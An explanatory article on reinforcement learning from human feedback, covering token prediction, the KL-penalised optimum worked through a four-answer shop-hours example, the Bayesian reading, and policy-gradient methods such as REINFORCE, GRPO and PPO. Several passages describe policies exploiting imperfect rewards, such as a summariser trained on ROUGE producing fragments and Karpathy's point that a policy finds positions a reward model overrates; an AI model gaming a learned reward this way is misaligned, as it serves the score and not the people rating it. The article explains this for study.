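# Language models as policies that choose words, and the human annotation behind RLHF

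## Background: predicting the next word and choosing it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of what the models write. A language model is first trained on a large body of existing text to predict how likely each word is to come next. RLHF then trains the same network to choose words that people will rate highly. People compare the model's responses, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and further training makes highly rated responses more likely. The people who do this work, usually for pay, are called annotators, though papers also call them labelers, raters, contractors or crowdworkers.

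### Tokens and prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A vocabulary made only of whole words would always miss some names, typing errors and rare compounds. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) describes a remedy, byte pair encoding, that OpenAI later used for its GPT models. The procedure starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol, and counts again. For example, it might merge "t" and "h" early on, and "th" and "e" soon after. Common words end up as single tokens while rare ones stay in pieces, and the number of merges determines the size of the vocabulary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257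 tokens.

Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The shop opens at", it might assign 0.3 to "nine", 0.2 to "ten" and almost 0 to "purple". To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Training of this kind needs no judgments of quality. It takes text that someone else has already written and checks, at each position, what probability the model gave to the token that really came next. For a text of T tokens w₁, w₂, …, the loss (the number that training tries to lower) is

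L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

with the sum running over all positions t from 1 to T. This is the cross-entropy loss, as Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write it. Only the probability of the actual next token enters. If the text goes on with "nine" and the model had given "nine" a probability of 0.1, that position adds −log 0.1, or 2.30, to the loss; at a probability of 0.5 it would add 0.69. Training adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time to bring the sum down, and whatever probability "nine" gains, other tokens lose. A network that has had this training and nothing further is a base model.

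Researchers often convert the average loss per token into perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that remain plausible at each step. Ranzato and colleagues give a perplexity of about 50 for a good model on one of their datasets, and about 10,000, the size of the vocabulary, for a network with random parameters.

### Policy, action and reward

A courier driving across a town can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Each choice of direction at a junction is an action. The courier's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. At the station, for example, the courier might turn left seven times in ten and go straight the other three. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, in this case the minutes saved compared with the usual time for the trip. The courier receives a single reward at the end for the whole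 trip, so it doesn't show which choices saved time and which lost it. The courier learns by trying different routes and then repeating the choices made on quick trips more often.

The courier could also learn by riding beside an experienced driver and copying every turn. This gives the courier an answer at each junction, which is far more information per trip, but it covers only the roads the driver takes, and the courier picks up the driver's bad habits along with the good ones. Next-token training is learning by copying. When researchers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, the text so far corresponds to the junction, the next token to the turn, and the finished response to the trip. They don't have to rebuild the network, because it already gives every token a probability in every context and is therefore a policy. Reinforcement learning changes what makes training raise or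 lower those probabilities.

Developers usually turn a base model into a finished policy through the same three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they were used to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from the base model GPT-3. First, annotators wrote example responses, and the researchers continued next-token training on them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The data covered about 13,000 prompts. Annotators then ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts how well annotators would rate a response. The last stage was reinforcement learning, on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The policy produced a response, the reward model scored it so that nobody had to read it, and an update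 made high-scoring responses more probable.

### Why developers wanted more than prediction

Ouyang and colleagues argued that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". They attributed language models' made-up facts, toxic text and failures to follow instructions to that difference. For example, a web page that opens with a question may continue with four more questions if it is a school quiz. A good predictor gives that continuation a probability that matches how often it occurs, even though it is useless to someone who wanted an answer.

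One remedy is to give the model better text to copy, as supervised fine-tuning does. This helps, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to expect that copying would still fall short. One is that the loss does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. Suppose the example text gives the shop's opening time as "nine". A model that puts 0.1 on "nine" incurs a loss of 2.30 at that position whether it puts the other 0.9 on "9" or on "ten", though only "ten" misinforms the customer. Another reason is that the loss pushes a model to put probability on every human example in the data, including the poor ones. A careful editor could remove some of the poor examples, but the loss would still treat "9" and "ten" alike, since this follows from its formula.

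InstructGPT supported the argument, at least among its own annotators, who preferred responses from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

### From translation scores to human comparisons

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to text before they had human comparisons to use as a reward. Ranzato and colleagues, at Facebook, saw two problems with next-token training. First, the model always continues text written by people during training but continues its own text in use, so one odd word can lead to stranger ones. They named this exposure bias. Second, the training loss scored one word at a time, while researchers judged translations by BLEU and summaries by ROUGE, which measure how many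 words or short word sequences a text shares with a human reference. Ordinary training could not raise these scores directly because they do not vary smoothly with the network's parameters. Reinforcement learning does not require that smoothness, so Ranzato and colleagues treated the choice of the next word as an action and the BLEU or ROUGE score of the finished text as the reward.

Reinforcement learning from random parameters never converged in a reasonable time. With some 10,000 words to choose from at each of 10 to 30 positions, a random policy has almost no chance of producing a sentence worth reinforcing. So the researchers first trained the network to predict the next word. They then used reinforcement learning on the last two or three words of each sentence, then on a few more, until it covered the whole sentence. Translation between German and English improved from 17.74 to 20.73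 on BLEU, and headline writing from 13.01 to 16.22 on ROUGE. But the headline model trained with ROUGE as its reward scored only 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the model trained only to predict the next word.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of Google's combined English-to-French models from 40.35 to 41.16 but did not improve human ratings. Bilingual raters scored 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, giving the translations 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after. The sample and the BLEU gain were both small, so the raters could have missed a slight improvement. Still, the researchers were doubtful enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data.

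*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) gives a clearer case of a score rising while readers' ratings fell. Paulus and colleagues rewarded a summariser of news articles with one version of ROUGE, and its average on that measure rose from 35.49 to 39.08. Five people then rated each summary of 100 articles. Readability, on a scale from 1 to 10, had fallen from 6.76 to 4.18. One summary of a motor-racing report ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and still outscored the plain predictor's version, 50.00 to 41.58 on a related ROUGE measure. ROUGE counts overlap with a reference summary, and fragments can overlap with it as well as sentences do. When the summariser was trained on the prediction loss and the ROUGE reward together, readability recovered to 7.04, slightly above the predictor's. So reinforcement learning could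 help, provided that something else kept the text readable while the score went up.

A reward closer to what readers want would have to come from readers, but reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of trial and error, far more than anyone could watch and rate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem for video games and simulated robots. They showed a person two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a network to predict the answers and used its predictions as the reward for behaviour nobody had watched. The human judgments covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

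With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as they did with the true score as their reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, most games showed substantial learning, but in Qbert the system never got past the first level on human feedback. The tests that had no score were more telling. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons that they judged themselves instead of leaving them to contractors. It is hard to see how anyone could have demonstrated a backflip by working the robot's joints, or written a formula for a good one, but a person watching the clips can tell which attempt looks more like a backflip.

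In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues brought together the work on text and the work on human comparisons by training GPT-2 on a reward learned from annotators' choices among passages of text. They say that Böhm and colleagues were doing much the same for summaries at the time. A large base model also provided a competent starting policy, which Ranzato and colleagues had needed to train for each task.

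*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) draws on the history of the methods to explain a problem with moving from robots to language. Reinforcement learning developed around control problems with a definite standard of success, such as the least energy a machine can use on a task. A model of human preferences contains no such standard. People's preferences drift, and a single reward has to represent the wishes of many different people. This objection doesn't change how RLHF works, but it means that who the annotators are and what their employers ask of them matters a good deal.

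### A two-word answer

Suppose a model receives the prompt "Is the shop open on Sunday?" and can give only four responses: "Yes, certainly", "Yes, probably", "No, certainly" and "No, probably". Each word is one token, with the comma counted as part of the first. The policy therefore takes two actions: it chooses "Yes" or "No", then "certainly" or "probably". The first word makes a claim about the shop, and the second gives a degree of confidence in that claim. A base model's probabilities would reflect how people in its training text answered such questions about all sorts of shops. An annotator judges the two words together as an answer about this particular shop, whether or not the annotator knows its opening hours.

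## Writing text generation as a sequence of actions

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a description of a problem in which each choice affects the choices that follow. It lists the states, the actions available in each state, the transitions between states, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

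### State, action, transition and reward

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a sequence of actions. The state is the prompt plus every token of the response so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text. For the prompt "Is the shop open on Sunday?", the first state is the prompt alone. If the policy chooses "No", the next state is the prompt followed by "No". If it then chooses "probably", the response in this example is finished. A real vocabulary also contains a stop token that ends the response, so the policy also determines the response's length.

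The transition from one state to the next is much simpler than in most reinforcement learning. A courier who turns left may find the road closed, and has to drive there to find out. In text generation, each token is always added to the end of the text, so the next state is known as soon as the token is chosen. But in a conversation, the next state also contains the user's reply, which nobody can compute in advance.

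The reward model usually gives the reward at the end, based on the prompt and the whole response. The example replaces the reward model with a simple rule that gives 1 point for "No" and 1 point for "probably". The four answers therefore earn 0, 1, 1 and 2, in the order the previous section introduced them. Annotators might score this way if they knew that the shop closes on most Sundays and disliked overconfident answers.

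The probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training starts from a frozen copy of the model, the reference policy. Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4 as the first word. The second word is either "certainly" or "probably", and "certainly" has a probability of 0.3 after "Yes" and 0.5 after "No". Then "Yes, probably" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, "Yes, certainly" has 0.18, and each "No" answer has 0.20.

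### Tokens, segments or whole responses

Researchers can also treat the whole response as a single action. The policy sees a prompt, produces a response and receives a reward, and the process ends. This setup is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player picks one of several arms, and the choice does not affect what the next pull pays. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of this view is that the learner does not have to explore how the environment responds. The view also fits the annotators' work, since they usually compare finished responses.

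The bandit view treats a whole response as one action, which leaves too many actions to choose from directly. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens, so the policy still has to build each one from smaller choices. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects that the bandit view leaves no room for feedback on individual tokens. If an otherwise sound long answer gets a low score because of one wrong date, that score applies to the whole answer.

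Treating each token as an action avoids both problems. The policy chooses among 50,257 options, as the network already does, and a reward can in principle be assigned to the token responsible for it. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for the token-level process on these grounds and replaces the single reward for a response with a reward for each token. But annotators seldom have an opinion about a single token, which may be only a fragment of a word, so token rewards have to be inferred from judgments of longer stretches of text. When only the final score is available, that one number has to account for all 500 actions in a 500-token response.

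An action can also be a segment between a token and a whole response in length, such as a phrase, a sentence or a step in an argument. If each sentence is an action, "No, probably. The shop closes on most Sundays. Ring before you go." is three actions instead of a dozen or more. A reader can judge a sentence more easily than a token, and fewer actions share the final score. But segmenting requires a rule for where to cut, and any rule will sometimes separate a claim from the qualification that makes it true. Christiano and colleagues made a similar compromise when they asked people to compare clips of one to two seconds instead of single movements or entire games. In a conversation, each of the model's turns is a natural segment. A clarifying question may receive no reward itself but lead to a much better answer two turns later.

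A basic update is the same whether each token or the whole response counts as an action, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, writes the update for a whole response as a sum over its tokens, each multiplied by the same final reward. The choice matters once training gives some tokens more credit than others. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers commonly learn the reward for whole responses but then optimise the policy token by token.

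### What happens without a penalty

The most direct aim would be to maximise the expected reward, which is the reward of each response weighted by its probability:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

The reference policy's average reward is 0.42 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.02 points. Moving probability from any other answer to "No, probably" raises this average, which reaches its maximum of 2 when the policy always gives that answer. For any prompt, the average is highest when the policy always gives the response with the highest reward, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any split of probability among them gives the maximum, as long as all other responses have zero probability.

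Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They argue that neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent it. A policy that had tried every possible response would still settle on the best-scoring one, and even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, they write, nobody would want a language model that produced only one text. They list studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on a reward made the output less fluent or less varied.

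Korbak and colleagues' claim about a perfect reward is convincing for some requests and doubtful for others. Someone who asks for a poem about autumn every week wants variety, which a reward that scores one response at a time can't capture. But if they ask whether a shop is open, they just want the best answer. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for a single best output in tasks such as translation, but reply that a full set of probabilities lets developers measure how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

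Real rewards are imperfect, which is a stronger reason to avoid collapse. A reward model will score some responses far higher than people would, and a policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response may well put it on one of these.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

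D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The penalty is zero when the policy is identical to the reference policy and positive otherwise. The developer chooses β, which sets how many points of reward a given departure from the reference must gain to be worthwhile. At a β of 1, a policy that always answers "No, probably" receives 2 points but incurs a penalty of log(1/0.20), or 1.61. Its net score is 0.39, well below the reference policy's 1.02, which carries no penalty.

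A short calculation gives the best policy. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The expression in round brackets is a positive weight for each response. These weights don't add up to one, so let Z be their sum and divide each of them by it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Putting π* into the previous line gives

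J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | New probability |
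|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, certainly | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Yes, probably | 0.42 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| No, certainly | 0.20 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| No, probably | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.44 |

The weights add up to 3.34. The probability that the first word is "No" has risen from 0.40 to about 0.60. The expected reward has risen from 1.02 to 1.39, and subtracting the divergence of 0.18 leaves 1.21, the logarithm of 3.34.

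"Yes, probably" becomes less likely even though it earns a point, because only differences in reward matter. Adding ten points to every response would multiply all the weights by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. "Yes, probably" and "No, certainly" earn the same reward, so the first remains about twice as likely as the second, as it was under the reference policy.

The result depends heavily on β. When β is 0.1, "No, probably" gets more than 99.9% of the probability, which is effectively collapse. When β is 10, its probability rises only from 0.20 to 0.22.

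*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training under this penalty as redistributing probability within the distribution the model already has. By the formula, if one response is a millionth as likely as another under the reference policy, its reward must be 13.8 points higher (the natural log of 1,000,000) for the two to become equally likely at a β of 1. Even if annotators think the less likely response is by far the best, the penalty will keep it rare unless its reward is higher by about that much.

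### The same result one word at a time

A real model has far too many responses to list in a table, so it needs the optimum as a rule for choosing the next token. Rafailov and colleagues give the equations for this. They use the value of a state, V, which measures how much reward the policy can still expect from there, with the penalty taken into account. For a state s, an action a and the state s′ that follows,

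V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp([r(s, a) + V(s′)]/β)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the value after the final token is zero. The best probability of a token is then

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp([r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)]/β)

The calculation works backwards from the end of the response. After "Yes", the two possible endings have total rewards of 0 and 1, so the value is log(0.3 × e⁰ + 0.7 × e¹) = log 2.20, or 0.79. After "No", the total rewards are 1 and 2, so the value is log(0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e²) = log 5.05, or 1.62. This second value is between the reference policy's average total reward after "No", which is 1.5, and the best ending's total reward of 2.

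These values determine the probabilities for the first word. "Yes" gets a weight of 0.6 × 2.20 = 1.32 and "No" gets 0.4 × 5.05 = 2.02, which gives "No" a probability of 2.02/3.34, or 0.60. After "No", the probability of "probably" rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.73 gives 0.44, as in the table.

A small change to the reward shows how the first word depends on the second. Suppose that "No" no longer earns a point, and only "probably" does. Neither first word now earns a point itself, yet the optimum raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.64. The reference policy follows "Yes" with "probably" seven times in ten, but follows "No" with it only five times in ten, so "Yes" is more likely to lead to the point. The first word's probability thus changes because of a word the policy has not yet written, whereas in next-token training the target at the first position would be the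 first word of the example text.

The change in a token's probability also shows how much credit it has received. With the original reward, the log-probability of "No" rises by 0.41, that of "probably" after "No" rises by 0.38, and that of "certainly" after "No" falls by 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues used this relation to study direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method's derivation treated each response as a single action, but they showed that the trained policy still contains a reward for each token.

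### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence and rescales the product. Korbak and colleagues interpret RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. On their reading, RLHF trains a model to write what the reference policy would have written, given that the result was good.

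The derivation treats the response being "optimal" as an event with probability exp(r) when β is 1. A probability can't exceed one, so no reward can be above zero. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example meets this condition without changing the optimum. The four answers then have probabilities of 0.14, 0.37, 0.37 and 1 of being optimal.

Filtering reproduces the result without any training. Suppose we draw 1,000 answers from the reference policy and keep each one with a probability equal to its probability of being optimal. We would keep about 24 of the roughly 180 copies of "Yes, certainly", 155 of the 420 copies of "Yes, probably", 74 of the 200 copies of "No, certainly", and all 200 copies of "No, probably". About 44% of the kept answers would be "No, probably", the same share as before.

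Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that choosing the target probabilities and getting a model to produce them are separate tasks, and that either can go wrong. The reward may misrepresent what people want, or training may fail to reach the optimum that the reward defines. Filtering is slow since it discards so much text, but it can help tell the two failures apart, because if the filtered answers are bad too, the problem is in the target.

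The Bayesian reading is weakest on how strong the evidence should be. In an ordinary Bayesian problem, the strength of the evidence comes from an account of how the data arose. A doctor, for example, can look up how often a test is positive in healthy people. In RLHF the developer sets that strength by choosing β, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory offers little guidance on such choices. So the reading explains the form of the penalty, but a developer can't use it to decide how far to trust the annotators.

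### From a forecast to a disposition

Before training on a reward, the probability of 0.40 for "No" is a forecast that about four in ten texts that reach this point and continue with one of these answers will continue with "No". A researcher can test it on text the model has not seen, and it may be too high or too low.

After training, the new figure of 0.60 is how often the model will answer "No". It describes a disposition to act, so no collection of text could show it to be wrong. It also isn't an estimate of the chance that the shop is closed, since the same judgments about the same shop would have produced a probability of 0.50 if the developer had set β to 2.

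The second word raises a similar problem. The reference policy ended its answers with "probably" 62% of the time, and the optimal policy does so 78% of the time. A customer would take the word to mean that the evidence about opening hours is weak. But its frequency rose because it earns a point, which it would earn under this rule even if the hours were posted on the door.

Whether a probability of 0.60 is a forecast of the next word or a policy's chance of choosing it depends on how the model was trained, and can't be determined from the number alone. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any language model is the optimal policy for some reward, so even a base model, which nobody trained on a reward, counts as optimal in this sense.

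### Whether this is reinforcement learning

Some researchers doubt that RLHF should be called reinforcement learning, because the transitions are known, each response gets only one reward, and that reward comes from a model of people's opinions.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, focused on the reward in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), a post on X. He compared RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, which learned from games it won and lost and beat the best human players at Go. If AlphaGo had been trained with RLHF, its developers would have shown people pairs of board positions, asked which they liked better, and trained the program to reach positions that a reward model based on their answers scored highly. Karpathy expected this to fail because people's impressions of a position are a poor substitute for winning, and the program would soon find worthless positions that the reward model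 overrated. He called the reward models for language the same sort of "vibe check".

AlphaGo also has the other two features, because the rules of Go fix the position that follows each move and the result comes once, at the end of the game. AlphaGo still used reinforcement learning, so these features don't rule it out. The important remaining difference is the learned reward, which affects what the policy learns to do more than how it learns.

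Karpathy still thought RLHF useful, mainly because judging is easier than writing. Few annotators could write a good poem about paperclips, but most can pick the best of several. He also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. Since then, developers have trained models for reasoning with rewards from fixed rules, and Cai reports that these work better for reasoning than learned reward models. Such rules need an answer that a program can check, so they don't help with two of Karpathy's examples, summarising an article and telling a joke. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports that he later came to doubt reinforcement learning for language models more generally.

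*RL in Name Only* (2025) examines GRPO, the update method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. It argues that if the state is only the text so far, and every token gets an equal share of the final reward, the decision process reduces to a contextual bandit. The update then amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, filtered by their results.

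One reply is that training on the model's own responses makes an important difference. As the policy improves, it gets judgments on better attempts, whereas in ordinary supervised fine-tuning someone else supplies the text, which stays the same however the model changes. Developers can also choose not to divide the reward equally among tokens. *DPO Meets PPO* and *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* both give different tokens different rewards, which makes the order of the actions matter again.

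Korbak and colleagues object to the framework itself. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty leads to collapse, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. One such method they cite, generative distributional control, achieves results comparable to those of RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. But the target, π*, depends on the reward. If every reward is zero, π* is the reference policy, and training has nothing to change. Korbak and colleagues show that other methods can reach such a target, but not which method does so best.

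In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited RLHF's success to human feedback, which he said had the "transformational effect". He added that some ways of using this feedback are purely supervised, as when a person types a good answer. He wanted to keep reinforcement learning but use it as little as possible, because it needs so many trials. He preferred using the reward model to search for a good answer while the system is responding to using it to adjust the network beforehand.

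A fair test of LeCun's view would be to train two copies of a model on the same human judgments, but use reinforcement learning on only one.

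## Updating the policy, compared with training on text

Several research groups have run similar tests, comparing different ways of changing the same network. The basic step in reinforcement learning is a small variation on next-token training.

### The two gradients

Both kinds of training follow a gradient, the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises some quantity fastest. In next-token training, the quantity is the log-probability of a text that already exists. Its gradient is

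Σ ∇ log π(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where ∇ stands for the gradient and the sum runs over the tokens of the text. Every token counts equally, whether the text is good or bad.

In reinforcement learning, the quantity is the expected reward, a sum over far too many responses to compute. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

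The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, and a program can estimate an average from a sample. It has the policy write a few responses, scores them, and works out the gradient from those. This is REINFORCE, a method from 1992. It usually subtracts a baseline b from the reward, which gives this update for a single response:

(r(x, y) − b) Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The first bracket is the advantage, which is the response's reward minus the baseline b. If b doesn't depend on the response, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. This is because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so weighting every response by the same amount has no effect on average.

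This is the next-token gradient for a text that the policy wrote itself, multiplied by the advantage. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

### One update on the example

The network gives each possible next token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. When a text contains a token, the gradient pushes that token's score up by one minus its probability, and pushes every other token's score down by that other token's probability. The reference policy starts with "No" 40% of the time and "Yes" 60% of the time, so a text that starts with "No" pushes the score of "No" up by 0.6 and the score of "Yes" down by 0.6. A text that starts with "Yes" pushes the score of "Yes" up by 0.4 and the score of "No" down by 0.4.

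Suppose the policy writes "No, probably" and "Yes, certainly", which earn 2 and 0 points. The baseline is the mean reward, 1.02, so their advantages are 0.98 and −1.02. The policy still equals the reference policy, so there is no KL penalty yet.

| Answer | Advantage | Policy gradient's push on "No" | Next-token training's push on "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, probably | 0.98 | +0.59 | +0.60 |
| Yes, certainly | −1.02 | +0.41 | −0.40 |
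| Both together | | +1.00 | +0.20 |

The two methods treat the good answer almost identically, but next-token training also copies the bad answer, while the policy gradient moves away from it. Next-token training leaves a net push of 0.20 only because "No" was the less likely word. If the model were trained on a large sample of its own answers, that push would disappear, since 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. A model that copies its own answers without selection learns nothing on average, so everything it learns in reinforcement learning comes from the reward.

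The baseline makes single updates more reliable. Without it, "Yes, probably", which the policy writes 42% of the time, would have a multiplier of 1 and push towards "Yes". Averaged over all four answers, the push on "No" is +0.19 with or without the baseline, but the baseline reduces its variance from 0.39 to 0.06.

As the policy moves away from the reference policy, the program deducts β log(π/π_ref) from each response's reward. When β is 1, all four answers have the same net reward of 1.21 at the optimum, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

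### Practising on one's own text

The policy gradient also trains the model on text that the model wrote. This addresses exposure bias, which Ranzato and colleagues had identified as the lack of such training. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, write that a model trained only on people's text may depend too heavily on a perfect context, so its errors accumulate rapidly over a long text.

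Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip at each token. A 100-token answer then contains 0.1 slips on average. If a slip also spoils every token after it, a 100-token answer contains about 5 bad tokens on average, and a 200-token answer contains about 19.

In the example, next-token training on "No, probably" doesn't train the model to finish an answer that starts with "Yes". A policy that samples its own answers starts 60% of them with "Yes", so it can learn from the rewards that "probably" is the better ending.

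Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that this argument applies to language models, because a model that can't delete what it has written can't recover from a mistake. They are right that it can't delete words, but it can often limit the damage with what it writes next, for example by adding "probably" after a mistaken "Yes".

The evidence is indirect. Translation programs often use beam search, which keeps several partial translations going and picks the most probable finished one. Translations tend to get worse when the search keeps too many, and some researchers blame this on exposure bias. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer widened the search from 5 candidates to 50, their pretrained translator's score fell by 0.25 BLEU. After they trained it with a policy gradient on a new kind of text, the same change lowered the score by only 0.02. This fits the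 argument, though the original drop of 0.25 was already small.

### Where the baseline comes from

With only four answers, the mean reward is easy to calculate. For a real model, the simplest baseline is a running average of rewards so far. It takes almost no computation, but it ignores differences between prompts. On a hard prompt, even the best response may score below the average, and training will then make that response less likely.

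A group baseline avoids this by comparing responses to the same prompt. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the policy writes several responses, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the others. Suppose the policy writes "Yes, probably" twice, "No, certainly" once and "No, probably" once. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so "No, probably" has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1, and each of the others has 1 − 4/3 ≈ −0.33. The drawback is that the policy has to write four responses for every prompt.

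GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, here 1.25, and divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43. The advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. Without the division, GRPO's advantages would be RLOO's multiplied by a constant. Dividing keeps the size of updates steady, but it also gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1.1 the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 2, so a difference of 0.1 that is only noise in the reward model changes the policy as much as a difference of a whole point.

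Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a value network, an additional network that learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. In the example, the correct predictions under the reference policy are 1.02 before the first word, 1.5 after "No" and 0.7 after "Yes".

PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of responses. Programs often make several updates from the same batch, and after the first, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. PPO therefore divides each token's new probability by its old one and stops pushing the probability further once this ratio is too far from 1, which is called clipping. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, a batch that favours "No" can raise that word's probability from 0.40 to at most about 0.48.

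In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that language models seldom need this protection. Researchers developed PPO for policies that start from random parameters, where one bad update can ruin the training. A language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less erratic. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. PPO also needs a lot of memory, since the program may have to hold four networks at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network.

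### Which word earned the reward

"No, certainly" earns one point, so its advantage is −0.02. REINFORCE applies this number to both words and barely changes their probabilities, although "No" earned a point and "certainly" missed one. These errors average out over many samples, because answers that start with "No" earn more on average than those that start with "Yes", but long responses require many more samples.

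A value network can divide the credit between the words. The predicted reward rises from 1.02 to 1.5 when the policy writes "No", then falls to 1 when it writes "certainly". The first word therefore gets +0.48 and the second −0.50, which still add up to −0.02. These credits depend on the accuracy of the network's predictions, so PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on them. At a λ of 0, each word's credit is the change in the predicted reward, as here. At a λ of 1, it is the final reward minus the prediction made just before the word, which gives "No" −0.02 again. Ahmadian and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the policy reached a higher reward with each increase, so in their setting, using predictions to divide the credit lowered the reward.

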